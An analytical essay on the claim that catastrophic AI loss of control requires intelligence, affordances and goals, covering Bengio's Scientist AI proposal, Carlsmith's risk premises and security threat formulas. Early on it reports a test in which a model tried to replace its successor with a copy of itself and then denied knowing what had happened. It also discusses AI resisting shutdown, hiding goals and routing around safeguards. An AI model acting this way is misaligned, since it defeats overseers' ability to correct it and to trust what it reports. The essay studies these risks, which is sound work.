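# Intelligence, affordances and goals as joint conditions for catastrophic AI risk

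## The claim that catastrophe needs intelligence, affordances and goals

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and twelve co-authors argued that loss of control can end in catastrophe (mass death, the lasting disempowerment of humanity or its extinction) only if the system combines intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goals. If they are right, developers could remove most of the danger by taking away any one of the three, without first working out how to give a very powerful system the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do.

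Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reach the claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* by looking at how companies train AI systems. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote. People have goals and sometimes lie to achieve them, so the model can pick up both the goals and the lying. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system to earn more reward, but the reward rarely captures exactly what they intended. Either way, a system can end up with a goal that its developers did not choose. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, since it achieves nothing when it is off. A system that resists shutdown is in conflict with the people who may want to switch it off, and if it is much more capable than they are, they may lose.

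The early steps of this argument have some experimental support. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, April 2025) describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model read in its input files that a new version was about to replace it. It planned to put a copy of itself in the new version's place, ran the command, and, when a human asked, said it did not know what had happened. Because this was a controlled experiment and no model escaped, it is evidence about whether models will act to preserve themselves, but much weaker evidence about whether one could succeed.

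### Scientist AI

As an alternative to such agents, the paper proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains data and gives probabilities for answers. Its first part, the world model, generates theories about what caused the observations and gives each a weight. This weight is proportional to the probability the theory assigns to the data, multiplied by a prior probability that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior (the usual choice) and two theories fit the data equally well, a theory that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight of the shorter one. Where the evidence does not settle the matter, several theories keep substantial weight, and the system carries that uncertainty forward instead of relying on one explanation.

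The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer. In principle it averages the theories' predictions by weight. In practice a neural network has to approximate the average, since nobody can list all the theories. Suppose two theories of equal weight put the chance that some action will hurt people at 2% and 60%. The inference machine should return 31%, whereas a system that had settled on the first theory would return 2%, and someone might take the action. The machine carries nothing over from one query to the next. Bengio and colleagues see three uses for it: speeding up science, checking the actions that other AI systems propose (they call this a guardrail), and helping people build smarter AI more safely. In 2025 all this was a research plan. Researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only on domain-specific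 theories short enough for a fairly small network to write out.

### The three pillars of agency

The standard account in decision theory describes an agent as something that acts as though it has beliefs and preferences, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Real systems only approximate this, so the paper uses a looser account based on three "pillars of agency", each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

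A system's affordances are the actions open to it, and so its capacity to change the world. The paper's limiting case is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed. The paper counts this person as having zero affordances, because no amount of intelligence lets them affect anything. *The Scientist AI*, a later overview from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, adds examples with more affordances. A weighing scale can only display weights, a chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

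A goal-directed system prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and acts accordingly. The paper describes this as breaking a symmetry, because the system favours one outcome even though nothing in the evidence does. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. By contrast, log likelihood training rewards a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) only for giving high probability to whichever class turns out to be correct, so the classifier has no preference about which class that is. If the designers change the objective so that one class counts double, the classifier does have a preference in the paper's sense. A cancer detector that leans towards "tumour" because its designers fear missed cases would have such a preference.

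By the same test, a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals. Its developers usually give it some when they train it to follow instructions and please human raters. A user can also give it a goal by stating one in a prompt and running the model in a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model's outputs and new observations back to it and carries out actions.

Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge, reason with it and make inferences. The paper relates intelligence, affordances and goals to choice. More affordances give a system more actions to choose from, a goal is itself a choice of what to value, and a more intelligent system can choose its actions more precisely. A goal also requires memory, because a system has to keep a lasting record of the goal to pursue it. This is part of the reason for building the inference machine without memory.

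### The wording of the claim and its scope

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goals to pose the dangers their paper describes. They conclude that eliminating any one of the three would be "sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk".

The conclusion is more guarded than the premise. If every one of those dangers needs all three properties, then eliminating one property should eliminate all of the dangers, yet the paper says only "mitigate most". It does not comment on the gap. The most likely explanation is that the properties come in degrees, and in practice a designer can lower one but seldom gets it to zero. The paper gives examples of this. An AI system inside a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) still has some affordances, because it can influence the people who operate it. Narrow systems, each competent in a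 single domain, might collude.

The conclusion also covers only loss of control, not misuse, where a person supplies the harmful aim and the AI system supplies the capability. The paper warns that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a bioweapon or write election propaganda. It also warns that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding the results back in. Against both, the paper proposes a second copy of the system that estimates the chance of harm and withholds dangerous answers, but it adds that technical measures will not be enough without law, regulation and treaties. The paper therefore does not claim that removing goals rules out catastrophe, since a system without goals could still help a person cause one.

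The paper also defines agency by these three properties, counting an entity as agentic when it can make choices in all three senses. Under that definition, saying that the danger needs intelligence, affordances and goals amounts to saying that it needs agency. Dividing agency into three properties is useful because it gives engineers three things to work on, but it gives no independent reason to think that the danger needs agency.

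The paper's survey of dangers gives little support to the claim that catastrophe needs goals, because the section is about loss of control to agentic AI and so would leave out dangers without an agent. In the April talk, Bengio said more broadly that all of the loss-of-control scenarios involve agentic systems, but this covers only the scenarios people have thought of so far. He gave a better argument in the same talk. An AI system that makes a mistake may kill somebody, but getting rid of humanity would take many actions, coordinated over a long period and perhaps across many systems. Mistakes would not be coordinated in this way, and a goal would explain the coordination. This seems right for catastrophes that an AI system has to plan and carry out over time. It doesn't obviously apply when the coordination comes from somewhere else, such as a human group or a market.

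The claim also doesn't specify how much of each property is needed. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, an October 2026 paper on legal rights for AI, borrows the definition but describes an agent as "sufficiently" intelligent, with "sufficiently many" affordances and "sufficiently stable" goals. The claim needs some threshold of this kind to guide anyone, because almost every useful system has a little of each property, but neither paper gives a number.

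### Why the design restricts two pillars

On the paper's definition, removing one pillar is enough to end agency, but Scientist AI is designed to restrict two. It aims to eliminate goal-directedness and cuts affordances to a minimum, while leaving intelligence free to grow. In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues say the system is non-agentic because it lacks affordances and goals, and that they want it to have general intelligence. Restricting both goals and affordances provides redundancy, because agency comes in degrees and an engineer can't simply check that it is absent. If some goal-directedness arises in training, or a user adds it on purpose, the system should still have few means of acting on it.

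The restriction on affordances comes from limiting what the system can output. Given the world model's theories, each query has one correct probability, and a system at the optimum of its training objective outputs exactly that number. It therefore cannot raise a probability to get people to do something.

Restricting both affordances and goals provides less redundancy than two independent safeguards would, because both restrictions depend on the answer being unique. A unique answer leaves the system no choice of action and no room to express a preference. Real training only approximates the optimum, as the authors acknowledge, and the approximation error leaves some slack in the answers. That slack is an affordance, and a hidden goal could operate through it. The authors reply that more computing power brings the network closer to the unique answer, so the slack should shrink as the system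 improves, which is the reverse of what they expect from present-day agents.

Even a perfect answer affects the world once someone reads it, as when an election forecast shifts the election. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that people consult such a system because they want its answers to influence them, and that several different forecasts may each come true once announced. In those cases, the single correct answer that the design relies on may not exist. The 2025 paper proposes avoiding this by asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence.

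### Where the claim came from

Bengio and colleagues credit the framework to two people. The first is David Krueger of Cambridge, who gave *Invited Talk 4* (2024) at a workshop on safe and trustworthy agents during NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They cite the talk as "Safe and trustworthy agents: an oxymoron?" to support the conclusion that removing one property is enough to avoid most loss-of-control risk. Student notes on Bengio's 2025 lectures, under the heading *Scientist AI*, contain a stronger version attributed to Krueger, in which any two of intelligence, affordances and "self" (internal goals and intention) are safe together but all three are dangerous. The students were reporting Bengio's account of Krueger's view, so the word "safe" may not be Krueger's. They immediately add that even a little affordance can make an agentic question-answering system dangerous, which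 fits poorly with a rule that any two are safe.

The second is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. For his contribution, the paper cites a Guardian column by Alexander Hurst and the recording of a conference session on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks before the paper appeared. Tegmark has since presented a version with different parts. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, these are domain intelligence, generality and autonomy. He holds that AI with one or two of them is a controllable tool, while AI with all three risks replacing humans entirely. His examples of tools are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars. Domain intelligence and generality both fall under what Bengio's paper calls intelligence, and autonomy seems to cover both affordances and goals. The two schemes can still agree on particular cases. A self-driving car has goals and can certainly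 act, but under both schemes it is relatively safe because its knowledge is narrow.

Bengio often uses only two conditions. In the April talk they are the intention to harm and the capability to harm, and by October 2025 they had their own slide in Bengio (2025), *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*. He chooses to work on intention because companies and countries are racing to raise capability and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone will stop them, whereas a scientist can still influence intention. Affordances are not a separate condition in this version. The slide includes only "intellectual capability", so a listener could fail to notice that restricting what a system can do is also an option.

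### Restatements by LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. The organisation has since restated the claim in softer terms. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues seems to date from 2026, since it compares the system with that year's frontier models. It keeps the three pillars and calls an entity agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them. It starts from the premise that removing any one pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks", and it drops both the requirement for all three and the phrase about most categories of risk.

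They support this with two cases. A highly intelligent system with strong goals and no affordances cannot affect the world, which is true by definition. A highly intelligent system with vast affordances and no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. The second case is more open to dispute, because a system with no reason to cause harm could still cause it by accident or at a user's request. They give no example of a system with goals and affordances but little intelligence.

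The design has also changed, and now has two parts. An estimator gives probabilities and has to be neutral. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and may be unreliable because the estimator checks its output. To keep goals out of the estimator, LawZero uses a property called consequence invariance. During training, the estimator gets no information about what its predictions caused in the world, so training cannot push it towards predictions because someone or something would prefer their results. Part of the method requires accurate answers to questions of the form "what would the probability be if you were to output this number?", and the authors describe getting them as an open problem.

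In July 2026 LawZero announced a mathematical treatment, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). In the announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero focuses on goals, warning that systems trained to imitate people and to optimise for outcomes can become goal-directed without their designers noticing.

The September 2026 description in *AI Safety* (2026) departs furthest from the original picture. The predictor has no goals, and an external scaffold provides the agency. The scaffold receives a goal from people, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as deploying a software patch. The 2025 paper had listed a scaffold around the predictor as one way the system could go wrong, but here it is part of the architecture. The system as a whole then has intelligence, affordances and a goal, so by the original claim it meets all the conditions for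 danger. Any safety it has must come from the predictor's honesty about what the proposed actions would do and from the controls around the system.

Researchers disagree about how well such checking can work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents theorems implying that a Scientist AI that screens prompts for a more powerful agentic AI cannot reliably block all the harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues had already required that the guardrail be at least as capable as the system it guards. The critics reply that if the trustworthy system is that capable and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted one.

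## What it means for three conditions to be jointly necessary

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always happens with it. A house fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat. Because each is necessary, firefighters can put out the fire by removing any one of them. In everyday amounts they aren't sufficient, since a living room contains wood, air and a warm radiator and usually doesn't catch fire.

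Bengio and colleagues claim that a loss-of-control catastrophe happens only if a system has intelligence, affordances and goals. Equivalently, if any of the three is missing, the catastrophe does not happen, and this is the whole safety argument. The claim does not imply that a system with all three will cause a catastrophe. People have all three, and hardly any of them cause catastrophes.

To refute the claim that all three properties are necessary, a critic needs a plausible route to catastrophe through a system that lacks one of them. A harmless AI agent that has all three shows only that they are not sufficient. The claim also leaves open how dangerous a system with all three is. Two people could both accept it while one thinks such a system has a 1% chance of escaping human control and the other thinks 90%.

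### The eight cases

If each property is either present or absent, there are eight combinations. The claim implies that seven of them are safe from a loss-of-control catastrophe.

| Intelligence | Affordances | Goals | Example | Under the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A highly capable agent with internet access | Possibly dangerous |
| Yes | Yes | No | A highly capable predictor that can run code | Safe |
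| Yes | No | Yes | A capable agent with no way to affect anything outside itself | Safe |
| No | Yes | Yes | A robotic lawn mower | Safe |
| Yes | No | No | Scientist AI, if its affordances were zero | Safe |
| No | Yes | No | A traffic light on a fixed timer | Safe |
| No | No | Yes | A weak chess program with no connection to anything | Safe |
| No | No | No | A pocket calculator with its display broken | Safe |

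"Safe" has a narrow meaning here, because a person could still misuse some of these systems. The three rows with exactly one property missing matter most, because removing one property from a dangerous system leads to one of them. If those rows are safe, the four rows below them are safe too, provided that removing another property never adds danger. That assumption seems right for planned takeovers but is less clear for accidents, since a less intelligent system with the same access may make more mistakes.

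The lawn mower example comes from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that uses Tegmark's properties of autonomy, generality and domain intelligence. The agenda describes systems with all three as the most difficult to align or control. This comparison is weaker than a claim of necessity, because it would still hold if some systems with only two of the properties were dangerous.

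A system's place in the table depends on what counts as the system. The 2026 version of Scientist AI belongs in the top row if its predictor and scaffold are counted together. The design in *AI Safety* also has a deployment layer that permits an action only if its predicted consequences stay within safety thresholds, which restricts the system's affordances but doesn't remove them. To guide a deployment decision, the claim has to apply to everything running together.

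The conditions a system meets can also change over time. Bengio and colleagues consider an AI that wants to preserve itself but lacks the intelligence and affordances to disempower humans. They think people might strike a mutually beneficial deal with it, but that the deal would probably last only until the AI became capable of a takeover.

### Three rules for matters of degree

Real systems have each property to some degree, so applying "remove any one" requires a rule for how the degrees combine. Three simple rules lead to different conclusions.

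Under a threshold rule, a system is dangerous only if it has at least a certain amount of each property. Under a product rule, the danger is the three amounts multiplied together, much as some defence analysts multiply capability by intent. Under a substitution rule, a large amount of one property makes up for a small amount of another. The simplest version adds the three amounts.

The table below applies the rules to one imaginary system. The scores and cutoffs are illustrative, and the scale has no upper limit. A system counts as dangerous under the threshold rule if every score is at least 3, under the product rule if the product of the scores is at least 150, and under the sum rule if their sum is at least 12.

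| Change to the system | Intelligence, affordances, goals | Threshold | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 6, 6 | Dangerous | 324, dangerous | 21, dangerous |
| Affordances removed | 9, 0, 6 | Safe | 0, safe | 15, dangerous |
| Affordances cut to 1 | 9, 1, 6 | Safe | 54, safe | 16, dangerous |
| Affordances cut to 1, then intelligence rises | 30, 1, 6 | Safe | 180, dangerous | 37, dangerous |

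Eliminating a property prevents catastrophe under the threshold and product rules, but can fail to under the substitution rule. Under the threshold rule, reducing a property by enough also prevents catastrophe, however intelligent the system becomes, but someone has to know where the threshold is. Under the product rule, a reduction only delays the risk, because growth in another property can offset it.

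A system with no affordances can do nothing, however intelligent it is, so the risk can't be a simple sum of the three conditions. It looks more plausible that intelligence can substitute for affordances when a system has at least a few. Bengio and colleagues argue that skills such as persuasion and hacking open up a richer set of actions in the real world. For example, how much a system can do when it can only talk to its operators depends on how persuasive it is.

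Things other than intelligence can also make up for limited means. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe three ways AI systems might gain power. The systems might be far more capable than humans, they might cooperate in large numbers because software is easy to copy, or humans might hand them power because they are useful, as when a military gives an AI control of its drones. Only the first way requires an individual system to be exceptionally intelligent.

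### When the conditions depend on each other

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system picked at random from some future population has a 0.9 probability of dangerous intelligence, 0.2 of dangerous affordances and 0.1 of dangerous goals. If these properties are independent, the probability that the system has all three is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018.

Independence is an extra assumption. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes in a related calculation, the multiplication rule of probability does not require it. The rule requires each probability to be conditional on the earlier ones:

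P(I and G and A) = P(I) × P(G given I) × P(A given I and G)

Now suppose that a capable system with goals always obtains the means, so the last factor is 1 instead of 0.2. If intelligence and goals are still independent, the result is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. This is five times the earlier result, although the three starting probabilities have not changed.

Dependence also changes which safety measures work. Suppose developers halve the share of systems with dangerous affordances, from 0.2 to 0.1. The independent estimate halves to 0.009, but the dependent estimate stays at 0.09 because capable systems with the relevant goals still acquire dangerous affordances. Halving the share of systems with those goals would halve both estimates, provided that goals don't also depend on intelligence.

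Whether or not the three properties are independent, the probability of having all of them cannot exceed the probability of the rarest one, which is 0.1 here. So if the necessity claim is true, showing that one property is very rare puts an upper limit on the risk from such a system, without estimates for the other two. This is a good reason to prefer removing one property thoroughly to reducing all three a little.

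### When removal sometimes fails

Even a ceiling of 1% per system may be too high if there are many systems. Suppose goal removal works 99% of the time and developers deploy 1,000 systems whose failures are independent. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 99.996%, and the expected number of failures is ten. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, goal removal could fail in only about one system in 100,000. A system in which goal removal fails has goals, but it would still need intelligence and affordances to be dangerous.

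The 1,000 systems might be copies of one model, so that the method either works on all of them or fails on all of them. There is then a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 1,000, and the expected number of failures is still ten. Identical copies are much safer than independent systems if a single system with goals could cause a catastrophe, but they are more dangerous if a catastrophe would take hundreds of cooperating systems, since the chance of hundreds of independent failures is negligible.

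The same reasoning applies to adding a second safeguard. Suppose that affordance restriction also fails in 1% of systems. If the two safeguards fail independently, both fail in one system in 10,000, and the chance of both failing in at least one of 1,000 independent systems is about 10%. If they fail for the same reason, a double failure in at least one system is again almost certain. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines Scientist AI alongside other alignment techniques, points out that layers of protection help only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. This problem applies directly to Scientist AI, because its restrictions on goals and affordances both depend on each question having one correct answer.

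### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put numbers on a chain of conditions comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of system (65%).
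2. There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

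The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his update gave no new figures for the premises. Raising only the two 40% premises to 60% would be enough, giving about 12%. In his sensitivity tests, the result ranged from roughly 1% with low inputs to 40% with high ones.

Carlsmith's "relevant kind of system" has advanced capability, makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understands how gaining power over humans would work. This definition covers intelligence and goals, but affordances are not a separate requirement. Carlsmith brings them in later, when he says that whether a system seeks power in practice depends on how its capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. Those circumstances include physical constraints and monitoring. So a system with bad objectives might behave well while people watch it closely and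 misbehave when they don't. In that case monitoring compensates for bad objectives, which is closer to substitution than to a separate threshold for each property.

Multiplying conditional probabilities does not assume that the premises are independent, but the person estimating the probabilities may still slip into treating the premises as independent. It is hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened and to revise the next probability accordingly. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that if the early premises come true, some common cause is probably at work and the later premises become much more likely. In a reply in the same document, Carlsmith suggests very rapid AI progress or general civilisational incompetence as possible common causes.

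The number of steps in the argument also affects the estimate. Soares points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>, whatever the subject, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. His own figures for a three-premise version of the argument are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's figures for that version still come to about 5%, but this is a weak check because he concedes that he had grown used to thinking in six premises.

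Carlsmith replies that some claims really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Merging the steps would make such a claim look more likely than it is. This seems right, so no general rule can settle how many steps to use. If one of the three properties tends to bring another with it, the estimate should include that link explicitly.

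A product also leaves out every route that doesn't pass through all the premises. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit, such as a developer building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He leaves out misuse altogether. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead adds two routes that both begin with transformative AI and an AI takeover. In one the AI is misaligned, and in the other it is aligned but humans cannot correct it:

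p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities were 0.5, the misalignment route would contribute 0.125 and the other route 0.0625, so counting only the misalignment route would miss a third of the total.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the general form, in which the total probability is the probability along the specified route plus the probability outside it. Dropping the second term means assuming that it is zero. Claiming that intelligence, affordances and goals are each necessary therefore means assuming that loss-of-control catastrophes have zero probability in the seven rows marked "safe".

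Carlsmith's exchange with Soares shows how to handle uncertainty about whether all the conditions are necessary. Soares offers an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that the result depends mostly on how sure one is that survival needs all three, and that one can't be 100% sure. The same applies to the claim that catastrophe requires intelligence, affordances and goals. Suppose someone is 90% confident that goals are necessary, and thinks that if they are not, a very capable goal-free system carries a 5% risk. The risk from that system is then 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%, and better methods of removing goals would not lower it.

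## Threat as capability times intent in security studies

Defence analysts have split danger into separate conditions since the Cold War, most famously in the equation "threat = capability × intent". Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the American political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Because Singer multiplied the two factors, perceived threat falls to zero if either of them does. A government could therefore reassure a rival by giving up weapons or by convincing the rival that it meant no harm.

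Later users dropped the words "perception" and "estimated", but Singer's equation describes what a government believes, which may be wrong. Suppose a rival's capability is 9 and its intent is 0.5, but the government estimates its intent at 0. The government perceives no threat, while the actual threat under the shortened formula is 4.5. If the rival's capability doubles, the actual threat doubles too, but the perceived threat stays at zero. Bengio's two-condition version has the same weakness. Someone who wrongly concludes that an AI system has no goals underestimates the threat more as the system becomes more capable.

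### Intent, capability and opportunity

Analysts of military and cyber threats often add opportunity as a third condition. A criminal gang might know how to write malicious software for a power station's controllers and want to extort money from the owner, but it has no opportunity if the controllers aren't connected to anything outside the building. The owner can't do much about the gang's skill or motive, but can disconnect the controllers.

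RMS, a firm that models catastrophe risk for insurers, describes a group that had the capability for mass-casualty attacks but not the intent. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) showed by bombing the City of London that it could carry out massive attacks on the British mainland. But it needed to keep the support of Catholic sympathisers who would not have accepted mass killing, so it telephoned vague warnings and limited the number of deaths.

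Intent, capability and opportunity correspond roughly to goals, intelligence and affordances. Military capability, however, includes tanks and missiles, which are means of acting and so closer to affordances than to intelligence. Opportunity depends partly on the target, since a burglar has more opportunity when a building is left unlocked.

The most important difference is between intent and goals. Analysts usually use "intent" to mean an intention to harm someone in particular, whereas Bengio and colleagues argue that even a harmless goal can lead a system to resist shutdown. An evaluator who looked only for hostility would miss such a goal. The security dilemma in international relations is a closer parallel. A state arms purely for defence, and its neighbours, who can't be sure of that, feel threatened and arm too.

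### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security widely used a longer formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. For example, with a 10% chance of attack, a 50% chance of success and 1,000 deaths from a successful attack, the expected loss is 50 deaths. Intent and capability mostly affect the threat factor, while opportunity mostly affects vulnerability. The formula is still standard across security and emergency management, according to *New risk assessment model* (Riedman, 2026).

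The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the formula works well for natural hazards. Engineers can estimate how often a river reaches a given height, whether the levee will hold and what the water would destroy. They used a version of the formula to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. The factors still affect each other a little, because better levees encourage people to build on the flood plain, which raises the damage when a levee fails.

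For terrorism, the council accepted breaking risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but concluded that multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate it. One reason was that the factors are usually not independent, which conditional probabilities like Carlsmith's can handle. The other was that a choice affecting one factor also changes the others, and a simple product can't represent this feedback.

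The objection doesn't affect the claim that catastrophe needs intelligence, affordances and goals, but it does apply to estimates of how much safer a system becomes when developers reduce one of the three without eliminating it.

### Cox's critique

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had already criticized the formula more broadly in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). He objected that it ignores correlations between its factors, that the risks calculated with it don't add up properly, that defenders can't use it to decide where to spend money, and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. His deepest objection was to assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents, who pursue their goals in light of what they learn.

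*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses invented cases to show how this goes wrong. In one, a defender has records of two types of past attack and can improve protection against only one of them. Type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so A seems the better choice to protect against. The attackers, however, know which of their members carried out each attack.

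| Who attacked | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks are about twice as likely to succeed as type A attacks for both groups. They look harder in the totals only because ordinary members carried out nearly all of them. If the defender strengthens protection against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

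Another of their cases shows why it matters what an attacker can find out. Attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker can make only one attempt and picks the plan more likely to work. An analyst using the formula would predict an attack with plan B and spend the whole budget defending against it.

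But suppose the attacker can discover beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that the answer is no, and the attacker then tries A. If the attacker can research both plans, they attack only when they know that one will succeed. The expected deaths under each defence follow from Brown and Cox's figures:

| Defence | Attacker can research neither plan | Attacker can research B only | Attacker can research both |
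|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Putting the whole budget on B is best only if the attacker can learn nothing useful. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn, and wants to limit the worst case, should split the budget. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences this way, comparing them across everything the attacker might know rather than relying on one set of probabilities.

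Risk estimates can also change the behaviour they are meant to predict. Suppose the defender ranks five attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. The attacker chooses the middle one instead, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker learned it.

The formula's defenders, led by Barry Ezell, replied that toy examples don't show which methods would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. Both answers seem right, but the toy examples show only that the formula can mislead. A department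 deciding whether to use it would also want to know how often it does.

An AI system with goals could cause the same difficulty, because it could look for ways around a safeguard. If its developers cut off its internet access, it might try harder to persuade its operators, so counting the affordances it has lost would overstate the gain in safety. A system without goals has no reason to look for another route, so the risk from it is more like the risk of a river flooding. If removing a system's goals worked, it would also make the remaining risk easier to calculate, at least until a person with a harmful aim started looking for routes for the system.

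### Ranking by scores

Many organisations have no probabilities to multiply, so they score each factor or label it low, medium or high. The order of the risks can then depend on the scoring method. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, repeats an example that Cox and two co-authors devised. Two biological agents have scores out of six for accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. Agent A has 3, 3 and 6, and agent B has 4, 4 and 4. If 3 and 4 count as medium and 5 and 6 as high, A is medium, medium, high and B is medium throughout, so A looks worse. The sums are equal at 12. The products are 54 and 64, which makes B worse. (Rozell prints 36 for the first product, but this doesn't affect the order.)

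Labels work worst when less likely events tend to do more damage. Rozell notes that ranking risks with a table of labels can then be less accurate than ranking them at random. AI takeover may well fit this pattern, since many people consider it both unlikely and very bad.

A risk score can look exact even when its inputs are rough. The National Research Council examined a security index for a hypothetical part of downtown Chicago, which officials had built by averaging experts' opinions about features such as fences, gates and parking. The index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after imaginary improvements, and officials called this a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The council could not tell what had fallen by 31%. It added that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the true order could be reversed, with 63 before the improvements and 55 after. Experts who scored an AI system's goal-directedness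 out of ten would face the same problem, with much less experience to draw on than experts in physical security have.

### Whether anyone can know another's intentions

Singer's equation needs an estimate of intent, and scholars of international relations disagree about whether governments can make one. Sebastian Rosato belongs to the realist school, which explains world politics mainly by states' competition for power and security. He argues that great powers can't be confident about each other's intentions. Intentions are in leaders' minds, where rivals can't see them, and leaders have reasons to hide them. They can also change when circumstances do or when a new leader takes over. Warships are easier to observe and take years to build. On this view, a careful state plans for what its rivals could do rather than relying on what they seem to want.

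Charles Glaser and other critics reply that states can learn about intentions from costly signals, which are actions that would set back a hostile state more than a peaceful one, such as giving up weapons that are mainly useful for attack. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be hostile or peaceful, and the rival lets inspectors into its missile bases. If 80% of peaceful states would do this but only 20% of hostile ones, the probability that the rival is hostile falls from 50% to 20%. If hostile states could hide their missiles elsewhere and would admit inspectors as often as peaceful ones, the probability stays at 50%.

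Costly signals are a good answer to the worry that leaders hide their intentions. They help less with the worry that intentions change, because a sincere government may lose office while its missiles remain. But planning on capability alone makes every strong neighbour a threat. American planners worry far more about North Korea's nuclear weapons than about Britain's, although Britain has more, and this is hard to explain without some judgement about intent.

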